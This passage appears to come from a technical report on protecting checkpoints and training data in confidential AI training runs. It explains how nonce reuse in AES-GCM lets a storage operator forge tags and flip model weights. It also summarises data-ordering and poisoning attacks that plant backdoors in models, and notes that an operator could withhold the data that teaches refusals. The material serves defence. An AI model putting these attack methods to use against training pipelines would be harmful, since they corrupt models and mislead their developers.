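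| When the crash happens | What is in storage | What the run loads |
|---|---|---|
| During the copy from the GPUs | Nothing new | Previous checkpoint |
| While the processes write shards | Some new shards, some of them incomplete | Previous checkpoint |
| After the last shard but before the manifest | All the new shards, but no list of them | Previous checkpoint |
| While the coordinator writes the manifest | An incomplete manifest, whose tag fails | Previous checkpoint |
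| After the manifest is on disk | A complete new checkpoint | New checkpoint |

This works only if the run never overwrites an old shard or manifest, and deletes the previous checkpoint only after the new manifest is safely on disk.

Smaller projects often get the same effect by renaming a file. *CropCop* (2026) describes a plant-disease classifier trained in time-limited sessions. Its training code writes each checkpoint under a temporary name, then renames it once the write is complete, so a partly written file never passes for a valid one. This is enough for one file on a trusted disk, but a confidential run has 1,024 files, and the storage operator can rename them too. The operator can't forge a manifest, because producing a valid tag requires the key.

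The manifest records the run, the training step, each shard's name and frame count, and the position of every tensor within the shards. Without the frame counts, an operator could cut frames off the end of a file undetected, because the tags of the remaining frames would still verify. The coordinator encrypts the manifest too, because it reveals the model's architecture. The coordinator stores the data key next to the manifest, wrapped (encrypted) under another key that a key broker controls.

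The manifest can't prevent the storage system from giving a false confirmation in step 5, whether through malice or a fault, and the run will detect the problem only when it tries to read the file. Keeping several older checkpoints limits the damage. The manifest also can't stop an operator from hiding the newest manifest and leaving the previous one, in which case the run would load the older checkpoint without an error. Preventing this requires a record outside the storage system.

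### Choosing the frame

AES-GCM could encrypt a whole shard as a single message. *Special Publication 800-38D*, the 2007 AES-GCM standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows up to 2³⁹ − 256 bits per message, or 64 GiB less 32 bytes. The limit comes from the 32-bit counter that numbers a message's 16-byte blocks, since 2³² × 16 bytes is 64 GiB. One GPU's 5.5 GB or a server's 44 GB would fit in one message, but the whole checkpoint would not.

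One large message would have only one tag, so a loader would have to read all 5.5 GB before it could verify the first byte, even if it needed only a small part of the shard. With frames, the loader checks and releases 1 MiB at a time, and several processor cores can work on different frames at once.

Long messages also make forgery slightly easier, since NIST notes that an attacker's chance of guessing a valid tag grows in proportion to message length. With a 128-bit tag, the chance per attempt is about 2⁻¹¹² for a 1 MiB frame, which has 2¹⁶ blocks, and about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for a 5.5 GB message. Both are negligible, so easier reading is the better reason to use frames.

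The illustrative checkpoint has about 5.4 million frames, and their tags take up 87 MB, or 0.0015% of the total. The nonces don't need to be stored if the loader can compute them from each frame's position. Computing them this way also protects the order of the frames. To read frame 7 of shard 512, the loader decrypts with the nonce for that position. If an operator has put another frame there, the tag doesn't match.

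### What a repeated nonce gives away

Two messages with the same key and nonce reveal the XOR of their plaintexts, as described earlier. NIST's standard explains why the loss of authentication is worse. AES-GCM computes a tag from the blocks X₁ to X_m, which hold the ciphertext, any label and their lengths:

T = (X₁·Hᵐ ⊕ X₂·Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ X_m·H) ⊕ AES_K(N, 1)

H is a secret number that depends only on the key. The last term is a mask that hides the sum, and it depends on the key and the nonce. If two messages of equal length share both, the mask cancels when an attacker XORs the two tags:

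T ⊕ T′ = (X₁ ⊕ X₁′)·Hᵐ ⊕ … ⊕ (X_m ⊕ X_m′)·H

The attacker can see everything in this equation except H, and can solve it as a polynomial in H. There may be several solutions, but the attacker can usually identify the right one using another repeated nonce.

H is the same for every message under the key, so one repeat endangers all of them. The attacker can take any frame from any checkpoint under that key, recover its mask from its tag, change the ciphertext and compute a valid new tag. Flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext. One bit of every 16-bit weight is its sign, so the attacker could reverse the sign of chosen weights without knowing their values. An attacker who knows the original plaintext can replace it with anything of the same length. If a run starts from a public model, the attacker might know the plaintext of its first checkpoint.

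This is more control than an attacker has over files encrypted with AES-XTS, so AES-GCM is the stronger choice only if nonces never repeat.

### How a restart repeats nonces

A natural nonce combines the training step, the shard number and the frame number. Each frame in a run gets a different combination as long as the run never returns to an earlier step.

Suppose the run saves at step 120,000, and a server fails during the save at step 120,500. The run reloads step 120,000, trains forward and saves at step 120,500 again with the same nonces. The contents usually differ because GPUs often add numbers in a slightly different order each time, which changes the last digits. The engineers may also have changed the learning rate. The operator can then compare two versions of up to 5.4 million frames. Deleting the unfinished files from the first attempt wouldn't help, because the operator may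 have kept copies.

A failure between saves doesn't repeat any nonces, so accidental reuse may be rare. But an operator can cause reuse at will by switching off a server during a save.

Several designs that look safer have the same flaw:

- The library keeps a running counter and saves it in the checkpoint. Loading the checkpoint sets the counter back. NIST requires that a loss of power not cause nonces to repeat, and suggests storing a counter value ahead of the one in use. But the storage here belongs to the adversary, who can return an older value.
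- The library draws random nonces from the training program's own generator. The checkpoint includes that generator's state, so after a restart it produces the same numbers again. Nonces have to come from the operating system's or the processor's generator instead.
- The library derives a new key for each save from a master key and the step number, and counts nonces from zero. A second save at the same step gets the same key and the same nonces.
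- A save fails while the program keeps running, and the library tries again with newer weights under the same checkpoint number. The library should number attempts, not successes. Sending the same ciphertext again is harmless.

One cure is a new random data key each time the run starts. The nonces can then be simple counters, because even an identical nonce does no harm under a different key. The other is to keep the key and put a restart number in the nonce. The 96 bits of an AES-GCM nonce have room for this:

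| Field | Bits | Room for |
|---|---|---|
| Restart number | 20 | About 1 million restarts |
| Shard | 20 | About 1 million shards |
| Checkpoint number | 24 | About 16.8 million save attempts |
| Frame | 32 | 4 PiB per shard |

NIST calls this a deterministic construction. The first part of the nonce identifies the device or context, here the restart and the shard, and the second part counts the messages within it. NIST suggests 32 bits for the first part and 64 for the second but doesn't require that split.

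The restart number is safe only if no two starts use the same one. If two copies of the run start from the same checkpoint and each adds one to the stored number, both will use the same nonces. A new random key also protects against this, because each copy generates its own. The better design therefore generates a new key at every start and keeps the restart number in the nonce as a second safeguard.

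### How long one key can last

A library can also choose a random 96-bit nonce for every frame. It then has to limit how many frames it encrypts under one key, because random numbers eventually collide. After q frames, the chance that any two share a nonce is about

q² / 2⁹⁷

NIST requires this chance to be no greater than 2⁻³² and limits each key to 2³² messages (about 4.3 billion), at which point the chance is 2⁻³³. The limit covers all machines that share the key. Only encryption counts towards it, so an evaluation job can read a checkpoint any number of times.

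For the illustrative run, the calculation is

5.67 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 1,048,576 bytes ≈ 5.41 million frames per checkpoint

2³² ÷ 5.41 million ≈ 794 checkpoints per key

At one save every 30 minutes, one key lasts 16.5 days, so a 54-day run like Llama 3's would need four keys. If the library uses a new key at every start, it stays well below the limit, because a run that stops every 3.4 days writes about 163 checkpoints between restarts.

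A key would last about one day with 64 KiB frames, and only three checkpoints with 4 KiB frames, the size of a disk sector. Giving each of the 1,024 shards its own key would instead extend the limit to about 46 years, but there would be more keys to manage.

The limit of 2³² messages doesn't apply to 96-bit nonces from a deterministic construction such as the one in the table. These nonces can't collide by chance, so only the size of the fields limits the number of messages.

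NIST is revising the standard, partly because of this limit. NIST (2024) announced that it would remove tags shorter than 96 bits and clarify its guidance on nonces. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) reported that participants at two public workshops had called the limit on random nonces a significant problem. It proposed two remedies: a version of GCM for a cipher with blocks twice as long, and approval of a method such as XAES-256-GCM, which uses a longer random value to derive a new key and nonce for each message.

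NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) makes the first remedy more concrete. It proposes a wide variant called wGCM, with 192-bit nonces and perhaps 2⁶⁴ messages per key, more than the illustrative run could ever use. NIST had not yet written a draft in June 2026, and comments closed on July 31, so a run that starts now should stay within the 2007 limits. The format described here already uses 128-bit tags and 96-bit nonces, so the proposed changes to GCM itself should not affect it.

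### Reading the shards with a different number of GPUs

A run may restart with fewer GPUs, and an evaluation job may use only a handful. Because each frame decrypts independently, a new process needs only the frames that overlap its part of the state. The manifest shows where they are.

Suppose the illustrative run loses 16 of its 128 servers and continues on 896 GPUs. If the state is one long array divided evenly, each GPU's part grows from 5.54 to 6.33 GB. The second GPU's new part begins 0.79 GB into the old second shard and ends 1.58 GB into the third. That GPU's process reads the last 4,527 frames of one file and the first 1,509 of the next, and decrypts less than 2 MiB that it doesn't need.

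The saving is smaller when the new arrangement splits each row of a matrix between GPUs. In a 16-bit matrix that is 16,384 columns wide, each row takes 32 KiB, so a frame holds 32 rows. If two GPUs each need half of every row, both need every frame. Either both read and decrypt the whole matrix, or one reads it and sends half to the other over an encrypted connection.

The shard number in the nonce has to identify the shard's place in the checkpoint, not the GPU that wrote the shard. Otherwise a process on a different machine couldn't compute the nonces it should expect. Each process also needs the data key for every shard it reads, which is one drawback of giving each shard its own key.

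### Compressing before encryption

A library that compresses its checkpoints must do so before encrypting them, because ciphertext looks random and doesn't compress. Even unencrypted weights are difficult to compress. NVIDIA found that LZ4, which looks for repeated sequences, saved almost nothing on the checkpoint of an ordinary language model. Methods that exploit uneven byte frequencies did better. NVIDIA's gANS shrank 16-bit weights by a factor of about 1.47, but momentum by only 1.06 and variance by 1.10. NVIDIA's overall figure of 1.18 doesn't carry over to the illustrative checkpoint, which has a different mix of data. If the 32-bit copy of the weights compresses about as well as the momentum, the illustrative checkpoint would shrink by a factor of 1.12, from 5.67 to about 5.1 TB.

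Compressing on the GPU, as NVIDIA does, also reduces the amount of data to copy and encrypt. However, it complicates partial reads, because a process can't usually start decompressing in the middle of a stream. The library should compress the state in separate chunks of, say, 64 MiB and record in the manifest where each one starts. It should also pad the files, since compressed sizes depend on the contents and would otherwise reveal a little about them to the operator.

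The loader reverses this order, checking the tag and decrypting before it decompresses, so the decompression code never handles data that an attacker has altered.

### Graphcore's checkpoint format

Researchers at Microsoft and the chip maker Graphcore described many of these ideas in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) and its conference version, *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023). Graphcore's processor, the IPU, has 1,472 small cores called tiles, each with its own on-chip memory. The researchers added AES-GCM engines between the tiles and the PCIe link to the host. These engines encrypt the code, training data and model state that pass between the chip and the host, so the host's processor needs no trusted hardware.

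Each frame is at most 1 KB, because the PCIe link supports no larger read. It holds a 16-byte nonce field, up to 992 bytes of encrypted data and a 16-byte tag. The nonce fields and tags would add about 183 GB to the illustrative checkpoint. The checkpoint would also have 5.7 billion frames, more than NIST's limit for random nonces, so even one checkpoint would need nonces from a deterministic construction.

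The Graphcore nonce is of this kind. It encodes

- the type of data, here a checkpoint;
- the restart number, which the papers call the epoch;
- the checkpoint number within that restart;
- the chip and the tile;
- the frame's index.

The hardware engine verifies only that each frame is genuine. Software on the tile compares the frame's nonce with the expected value and raises a security exception if they differ. This check stops the host from reordering frames or substituting another checkpoint.

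A separate security chip on the board manages restarts. When a job resumes, this chip gives the tiles the restart number and checkpoint number of the state to load. Each tile reads back its part of that state, adds one to the restart number and continues training. At regular intervals it writes a new checkpoint and then adds one to the checkpoint number.

The security chip also uses a separate key for each restart. It loads the previous run's key for reading and a new one for writing, both derived from secrets that the participants supply. The separate keys are necessary because, if a job resumes twice from the same checkpoint, both attempts have the same restart number and produce the same nonces. Reusing the nonces is safe only because the two attempts write with different keys, which holds as long as at least one participant supplies a fresh secret each time.

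The format suits the IPU better than a large GPU cluster. The chip and tile numbers in the nonce tie each frame to the tile that wrote it. The papers describe each tile reading back its own part, but not how a different number of chips could load the same checkpoint. The checkpoint holds the model's weights and the position in each data stream, but the papers don't mention the optimizer state that training a language model would need.

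The experiments also tested only part of the design. Vaswani and colleagues trained three small image classifiers on a single IPU. The largest took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, an overhead of 3%. Setup and shutdown accounted for nearly all of the overhead, and encryption during the run for only 4% of it. The researchers had not implemented secure resumption, so the prototype never restarted from an encrypted checkpoint. It also put code, data and checkpoints in a single key region, although each frame had its own nonce.

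Vaswani and colleagues left checkpoint freshness out of scope. Their design can verify that a checkpoint is the one the participants requested, but it cannot detect whether a newer one exists. They note that guaranteeing a restart from the latest checkpoint would require some form of trusted persistent storage.

### Plinius

*Plinius* (Yuhala, Felber and colleagues, 2021) did restart from encrypted state, on a much smaller scale. It trained models inside Intel SGX, the older TEE that protects a single process. It used a technique called mirroring, which keeps an encrypted copy of the model in persistent memory. A processor can address this memory like ordinary memory, but its contents survive a power failure.

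After every training iteration, Plinius encrypts each layer's parameters inside the protected process and writes them directly to persistent memory, avoiding the file system and the overhead of serialization. A crash during the write could leave a mixture of old and new layers, so the memory library keeps two copies of the data. It updates one copy and leaves the other unchanged until the update is complete. After a crash, it restores the damaged copy from the intact one. The previous manifest provides similar protection during a save to a shared file system.

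Each encrypted buffer has a random 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag. With five buffers per layer, this adds 140 bytes per layer. The nonces come from the hardware's random-number generator, so a restart doesn't repeat them. A 12-layer model needs 60 encryptions per iteration, so it would reach the limit of 2³² messages only after about 70 million iterations.

No server available in 2020 had both SGX and persistent memory, so Yuhala and colleagues used two. One had real SGX and imitated persistent memory with ordinary memory. The other had real persistent memory, Intel's Optane, and ran SGX in simulation. They compared Plinius on each with encrypted checkpoints on a solid-state drive:

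| Server | Model size | Faster saves | Faster restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real SGX, imitated persistent memory | Up to 78 MB | 3.5 times | 2.5 times |
| Real SGX, imitated persistent memory | Above 78 MB | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
| Simulated SGX, real persistent memory | All sizes tested | 3.2 times | 3.7 times |

The drop above 78 MB occurs because SGX gave programs only 93.5 MB of protected memory on that server. Above that limit, the system had to move pages in and out of protected memory, and encryption's share of save time rose from 66% to 92%. The figures of 3.2 and 3.7 highlighted in the paper's abstract don't include this paging overhead because they come from a different server, which only simulated SGX.

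To test recovery, Yuhala and colleagues killed and restarted a training job nine times over 500 iterations on images of handwritten digits. The error followed nearly the same curve as an uninterrupted run. When they turned mirroring off, each restart began from random weights, and the job took more than 1,000 iterations in total. This is good evidence that saving and restoring work after a crash.

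None of the crashes involved tampering, so they are not evidence of protection against a hostile storage operator. The encryption, as the paper describes it, does not tie a buffer to its layer, so an attacker might be able to swap two buffers of the same size. The published algorithm also stores the iteration number unencrypted and does not check for an old copy of the model.

### What has changed since

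The memory limit that constrained Plinius largely no longer applies. Plinius slowed down at 78 MB, and one GPU's shard in the illustrative run is about 70 times larger, but a confidential VM can hold all eight of a server's shards in protected memory.

Confidential training also no longer depends on an experimental chip. Asad and Grunseid measured training and inference on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs inside Intel TDX confidential VMs. They attribute the slowdown to a fixed delay for each operation the host submits and an added delay for encrypted traffic between GPUs. Graphcore's prototype left the links between its chips unencrypted, so its results didn't include the second delay.

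However, NVIDIA's newer hardware does less of the checkpoint work than Graphcore's chip did. Graphcore's chip output encrypted frames already in the format for storage. NVIDIA's encryption covers only the link to the confidential VM, so the checkpoint library has to encrypt the state again. In between, the VM's operating system and GPU driver handle the plaintext, so the run's owner has to trust them. But encrypting in the library allows larger frames and a layout that any number of GPUs can read.

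*MammothDP* (2026), a more recent system for training decision trees in a TEE, addresses freshness, which the Graphcore researchers set aside. It encrypts its state with AES-GCM and keeps a running hash of its history in a TPM, a security chip with a small persistent memory. After a crash, it recomputes the hash from the saved state and stops if the result doesn't match the hash in the TPM.

Coordinating many writers remains the least tested part of the procedure. Plinius ran on one server at a time and the Graphcore prototype on one chip, so neither had to combine shards from different machines into one checkpoint.

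## Feeding encrypted training data to the GPUs

A run reads its training data from the same untrusted storage that holds its checkpoints. The data's owner can encrypt it once, before training starts, and the run then only reads it. Decrypting text takes almost no compute. Ensuring that the run gets all of its data in the intended order is harder. An attacker who drops, repeats or rearranges valid pieces changes what the model learns without decrypting any of them.

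### The path of a batch

The data loader is the part of the training program that turns files into batches, the groups of examples that the model processes in one step. In the illustrative run, each of the 128 confidential VMs has its own data loader. A batch reaches the GPU as follows:

1. The loader works out which frames of which shard hold the next examples and requests them from the storage system.
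2. The frames arrive as ciphertext in the kernel's bounce buffer, and the kernel copies them into the VM's private memory.
3. The loader checks each frame's tag and decrypts the frame.
4. It decodes the contents. Text may need decompressing and splitting into tokens, the word fragments that a language model works with. Images and video need converting to pixels.
5. It shuffles the examples in a buffer, so that neighbours in a file don't all land in the same batch.
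6. It packs short documents end to end into sequences of a fixed length, say 8,192 tokens, so that the GPUs don't waste time on padding.
7. NVIDIA's driver encrypts the batch again under a different key and passes it through its own bounce buffer to the GPU.

The loader handles plaintext from step 3 onwards, so the owner has to approve its code, including any image or video decoders.

Loaders fetch data ahead of time so that the GPUs don't have to wait for it. This prefetch buffer can hold plaintext as long as it stays in the VM's private memory and the VM never swaps that memory to disk. Some clusters also cache the dataset on each server's local drive, which belongs to the host, so the cache should keep the frames encrypted and the loader should check their tags on every read, not just after the first download. Caching decoded images or video saves processor time, but the loader has to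 encrypt them again before writing them to the drive, using a key that never leaves the VM.

### How little bandwidth text needs

Suppose a cluster the size of Meta's, with 16,000 GPUs, reads 15 trillion tokens in 54 days. Each token takes 4 bytes, because a vocabulary of more than 65,536 tokens doesn't fit in 2:

15 × 10¹² tokens × 4 bytes = 60 TB

60 TB ÷ (54 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 13 MB/s

That is the rate for the whole cluster. Sommer and colleagues measured AES-GCM at 4.2 GB/s per core in a confidential VM, and at that speed decryption would use 0.3% of one core. GPUs that hold different parts of the same model need the same text, so several servers may each decrypt a copy, but even a hundred copies would need a third of a core in total. The illustrative run has about a sixteenth as many GPUs and would read about 0.8 MB/s. One checkpoint from that run is as large as all the text the larger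 cluster reads in five days.

Video needs far more data. If each of 10,000 GPUs consumes 50 MB/s, the cluster reads 500 GB/s. Decrypting this takes about 36 fast cores, assuming each decrypts 13.9 GB/s, or 119 cores at 4.2 GB/s each. Even the larger number is less than a tenth of a core for each of the cluster's 1,250 servers, and decoding the video would probably take much more computation. Storage is the tighter limit, since 500 GB/s would use most of the bandwidth of Argonne's Lustre system. Each server would also need 24 GB of private memory to prefetch one minute of video.

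Protection slows many small reads more than a few large ones. Chrapek and colleagues tested sNVMe-oF, the design that encrypts in the network card, and found that protection initially cut small reads per second by 40 to 50%. With four or five cores issuing requests, the loss fell to 1 or 2% for sequential reads and 5% for random ones. Encryption added about 9 microseconds to each read, a delay that prefetching would hide.

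### Frame size and file format

The loader has to fetch and decrypt every frame that an example touches. For an example at a random position, it reads the length of the example plus one frame on average. Smaller frames reduce the amount of unneeded data read but require more nonces and tags. The figures in the table are for an example of 8,192 tokens (32 KiB), with a combined 32 bytes for the nonce and tag in each frame.

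| Frame size | Extra storage for 60 TB of text | Data to read for one example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KiB, including the 32 bytes | 1.9 TB (3.2%) | 33 KiB |
| 4 KiB | 470 GB (0.8%) | 36 KiB |
| 64 KiB | 29 GB (0.05%) | 96 KiB |
| 1 MiB | 1.8 GB (0.003%) | 1,056 KiB |

Graphcore uses the smallest frames. An early version of gocryptfs, an encrypted file system, used 4 KiB frames with 32 extra bytes, according to its *File Format* page. Even the largest frames are practical for text. Reading every example from a random place in 1 MiB frames would raise the larger cluster's traffic from 13 to about 425 MB/s, which one core could decrypt using a tenth of its time. A loader can avoid most of the extra traffic by reading whole frames in random order and shuffling their contents in memory.

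Some common data formats, such as Parquet, already have suitable encryption. Parquet stores tables column by column, in units called pages. Apache Parquet's *Parquet Modular Encryption* describes encrypting each page and its header separately, so a reader can decrypt only the parts it needs. Apache Arrow, a library that reads and writes Parquet files, authenticates each page together with its row group, column and page number, which prevents an attacker from moving it. Apache Parquet notes that each page needs two encryptions, so one key covers about 2.1 billion pages under NIST's limit on encryptions per key.

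A label for the whole file prevents an attacker from swapping one file for another only if the loader gets the label from a trusted source. Apache Arrow can store the label inside the file, but a loader that reads it from there can't detect a swap, because the substituted file contains its own label.

Cutting off the end of a file is another way to remove data. Apache Iceberg manages large collections of data files, and its *gcm stream spec* binds each block to its file and position. As with a checkpoint shard, the reader also needs the file's true length to detect a cut. Iceberg's Rust code takes this length from the file's key metadata, because using the length reported by the storage system would hide the cut. A training dataset needs the same information for every shard, which its owner can provide in a manifest of shard identities and lengths, like the one for a checkpoint.

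### Graphcore's confidential data streams

In the Graphcore design, Vaswani and colleagues feed training data to the chip in confidential data streams, each a sequence of examples encrypted under one key. For training data, the nonce of each frame combines

- a code for the type of stream, here training data;
- the stream's number;
- the frame's index within the stream.

The nonce doesn't depend on the batch size, the memory address or the tile (core) that will read the frame. A hospital could therefore encrypt its scans once and use them to train many models with different batch sizes. If the nonce contained a batch number, the hospital would have to encrypt the whole dataset again for each new batch size.

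This also means a stream can never change. If the hospital corrected a few records and encrypted the stream again with the same key and stream number, it would reuse the same nonces for different contents. A corrected dataset needs a new key or a new stream number.

During training, the host copies frames into a buffer in its own memory, and the tiles read them from there. The compiler fixes in advance which tile reads which frame, and when. Each tile checks the nonce of every frame it reads, as it does when loading a checkpoint, so it rejects frame 8 if it arrives in place of frame 7, and it also rejects a second copy of frame 7.

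Vaswani and colleagues define the integrity of training to mean that the final model is identical, bit for bit, to the one the run would have produced without an attacker. Authenticating each frame separately would not guarantee this, because the order of the frames also affects the result.

Several owners can contribute data, each encrypting it with their own key and releasing that key only after checking an attestation. A tile can use only one key at a time, so the compiler gives each owner's stream its own set of tiles and then combines the decrypted examples over the chip's internal network. Each encryption engine holds 16 keys at once, and a job that needs more has to stop at set points while the security chip loads others. Untrusted host software requests these key changes, but a request at the wrong moment only makes decryption fail. The design relies on each owner to supply good data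 and does not protect against an owner who poisons their own stream.

In this design the owners must also do all the decoding and preprocessing, because the server has no trusted CPU. Vaswani and colleagues proposed an alternative, which they left for future work, in which a TEE on the CPU decrypts, preprocesses and combines the data, then encrypts it again for the chip. Confidential GPU servers now work in much the same way, with the data loader in the VM, instead of the tile, checking each frame against its expected position.

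### What an attacker gains by changing the order

Training adjusts the weights after every batch, so each batch acts on weights that earlier batches have changed. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the weights θ after N steps of simple gradient descent, with learning rate η and loss Lⱼ for batch j, approximately as

θ_N+1 ≈ θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σ_k<j ∇∇Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇L_k(θ₁)

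The first sum is the same in any batch order. The double sum pairs each batch with the batches before it, so an attacker can control this term by choosing the order.

In the main experiments, the attacker sits between the disk and the training program and has no access to the model. It watches the first epoch (one full pass through the data) and trains a smaller model on what it sees. It then ranks the examples by how badly this smaller model predicts them and delivers them in a new order, such as from lowest error to highest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, reordering whole batches cut accuracy from 90.5% to between 78 and 80%. Regrouping the individual images into new batches cut it to about the level of guessing. On a news classification task, reordering whole batches made almost no difference, but regrouping the examples cut accuracy from 91% to as little as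 57%.

The damage can last until the end of training. One model, attacked only during the tenth of 100 epochs, finished 3 percentage points less accurate. Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only genuine images. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger in the input. They chose images whose combined effect on the weights resembled that of images containing the trigger. With full access to the model, the best attack made the model assign the attacker's chosen label to 91% of triggered images, compared with about 10% for a normal model. Without access, the success rate was 68%. A less conspicuous trigger lowered the rates to 34% with access and 18% without.

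These attacks would be much harder against a language model trained confidentially. The attacker has to read the examples to rank them, which encryption prevents. The attacker also has to observe a first epoch before attacking, but a language model may train on most of its text only once. Forming new batches in every epoch also helped, limiting the accuracy loss from reordering whole batches of CIFAR-10 images to 1.6 points.

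*Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer attack with a smaller effect. Choosing which 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits came first cut accuracy from 95.93% to 95.04% after five epochs. Li, Qiu and colleagues ran each setting only once, and placing 20 digits first did more damage than placing 50, so some of the difference may be chance. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for predicting the effect of any order from a single training run, and uses it to search for good orders. An attacker could use the method to search for bad orders, but would need the plaintext of both the batches and the checkpoints.

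An operator needs no such skill to drop or repeat data. If the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests are in their own directory, the operator can withhold that directory. The operator may also recognise a public dataset by its file names and lengths, and would then know what each encrypted frame contains.

Repeating data could strengthen an attack that began elsewhere, such as with pages planted on the public web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports tests that resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, on a mixture of clean and poisoned text. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model was trained on, not on their share of the data. Packing many poisoned samples into each batch made the attack less efficient, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps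 to learn the behaviour. An operator able to repeat poisoned shards and spread the copies across batches might therefore make a small number of planted pages more effective, although nobody in these studies tested that combination on encrypted data.

### Checks in the data loader

The loader can prevent these changes if it decides the order itself. It generates a secret random seed inside the VM, derives the order of the frames from that seed and the manifest, and accepts only the frame that belongs at each position. All 128 loaders need the same seed so that together they cover every frame exactly once. The run's encrypted checkpoint records the position the run has reached.

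If a frame fails its check, the loader has to stop the run or at least request the same frame again. Some data loaders log an error and skip a damaged file, which would let an operator remove any example by changing one byte of its frame.

The host can also affect order through timing, because it decides when each of the VM's processors runs and when each read completes. A loader with several worker threads should therefore assemble batches in the planned order, not the order the workers finish in. *Machine Learning with Confidential Computing* (Mo, Tarkhani and Haddadi, 2022) cites earlier work in which interfering with thread scheduling alone made a model less accurate.

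### What the reads reveal

Even if the operator can't change anything, it can see which files the run reads, how much it reads and when. If web pages, computer code and mathematics are in separate directories, the operator can work out the proportions of the data mixture, which developers often keep secret, and see whether they change late in training. Repeated reads of one directory show how many epochs the run spends on it. If the loader fetches one document at a time, the sequence of read sizes may be enough to identify a known collection.

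Fixed-size reads hide document lengths with little storage overhead. If the owner stores the 60 TB in 60,000 files of about 1 GB and pads the last 1 MiB frame of each, the padding adds about 31 GB, or 0.05%. Mixing the sources before encryption also hides each source's share of the data. For text, the simplest approach is to shuffle the whole dataset, encrypt it, and then read it from beginning to end, so that the operator learns only how far the run has progressed.

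Graphcore's checkpoints reveal this progress directly. They include the current offset of every data stream in plaintext, because the untrusted host needs these offsets to resume feeding the chip. Two checkpoints taken 100 steps apart therefore show how much data each step uses and how much comes from each owner. A loader inside a confidential VM requests its own data, so it can keep the offsets encrypted.

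Visible reads do more harm when training relies on differential privacy, which adds noise so that the finished model reveals little about any one record. A parameter ε measures the privacy loss. When each step uses a random sample of m records out of n, the loss per step falls to

ε′ = log(1 + (m/n)(e^ε − 1))

For ε = 1 and a sample of 0.01% of the data, the privacy loss ε′ is about 0.00017. Sasy and Ohrimenko (2020) point out in *Oblivious Sampling Algorithms for Private Data Analysis* that this holds only if the sample stays secret. If an attacker can see which records each step reads, the loss goes back up to 1, and the run needs more noise to give the same guarantee.

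The crudest way to hide which records are in the sample is to read the entire dataset for every batch. With 60 TB of text and batches that each contain 0.01% of it, this means reading 600,000 TB per epoch. Sasy and Ohrimenko's method needs one scan and two oblivious shuffles per epoch. An oblivious shuffle rearranges encrypted data through reads and writes that look the same whatever the new order is. If each shuffle reads and writes the dataset twice, the total is about 540 TB, which is as much as the illustrative run writes in checkpoints in two days.

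On newer hardware, a simpler option for text is to keep the whole dataset in memory. Split over 128 servers, a 60 TB dataset takes about 470 GB per server, which a large confidential VM can hold. Each server could read its share once, from beginning to end, and then choose examples from memory, where the operator can't see which ones it chooses. It would have to reload its share after every restart.

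Video datasets are too large for this. General-purpose oblivious storage hides every access but adds a lot of traffic. *LAORAM* (Rajat, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) describes the standard method, PathORAM, which arranges blocks in a tree. To fetch one block, PathORAM reads every block on a path from the root to a leaf, moves the requested block to a new random path and writes the old path back. By the paper's formula, a 60 TB dataset in 1 MiB blocks would need about 25 block reads and 25 writes per requested block. The larger cluster's text traffic would still be only about 320 MB/s in each direction, but 500 GB/s of video would become 12.5 TB/s.

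In training, the data that each batch will need is known in advance. Rajat and colleagues use this to group the blocks for upcoming batches onto the same paths, which made their system about five times as fast as PathORAM. They tested it on embedding tables, which store a vector for each word or product in a model, and not on files in shared storage. Even with the same speedup, the video cluster would need to read about 2.5 TB/s and write just as much. The reads alone would need almost four times the bandwidth of Argonne's Lustre system.

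## Holding the keys so that no single machine is needed

Checkpoint keys have to outlast every server in the run without becoming available to the people who operate the servers. The simplest option is to keep each key inside the processor that wrote the checkpoint, since the key never crosses the network and nobody has to run a key service. But a run saves checkpoints because machines fail, and a key that exists in only one chip is lost if that chip fails.

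### Sealing to a chip, a program or a signer

Sealing means encrypting data under a key that a chip derives from its own permanent secret. The chip can mix the identity of the running software into the derivation:

K_seal = KDF(chip secret, software identity)

A KDF is a key derivation function, such as the HKDF that fscrypt uses. The software identity can be either the program's measurement or its signer's public key, and Intel's SGX offers both.

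| Key derived from | After a software update | Who else on that chip can decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Chip secret alone | Still works | Any program that can request the key |
| Chip secret and program | Data is lost, unless the old program re-encrypts it first | Nobody |
| Chip secret and signer | Still works | Any program from the same signer, including old versions with known flaws |

All three keys depend on the chip secret, so none of them survives a dead processor. If each of the 128 servers in the illustrative run sealed its own shards, the permanent loss of one server would remove 44 GB from every checkpoint in storage. The other 5.63 TB would be useless, because a checkpoint works only as a complete set. Suppose each server has a 1% chance of failing for good during the run. The chance that at least one of them does is

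1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 72%

AMD SEV-SNP lets a confidential VM request a sealing key from the security processor built into the CPU, and the VM chooses whether the key depends on its measurement. Intel TDX launched without an equivalent, so a TDX VM usually gets its long-term keys from outside. A TPM can withhold a key unless its record of the boot software matches an expected value or one that a named signer has approved. Cloud VMs usually have a virtual TPM, which is software and protects nothing from the host unless it also runs inside the confidential hardware.

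Sealing still suits data that can be replaced if lost, such as a cache of training data that should survive a reboot, but checkpoints need a key that comes from outside the server.

### Wrapping one key with another

The usual arrangement has three levels of keys. Each random data key encrypts one checkpoint. A run key encrypts the data keys, and a key broker holds the run key. A root key, ideally kept inside a hardware security module (HSM), protects the run keys of all the owner's projects. An HSM is a device that uses keys on request without revealing them.

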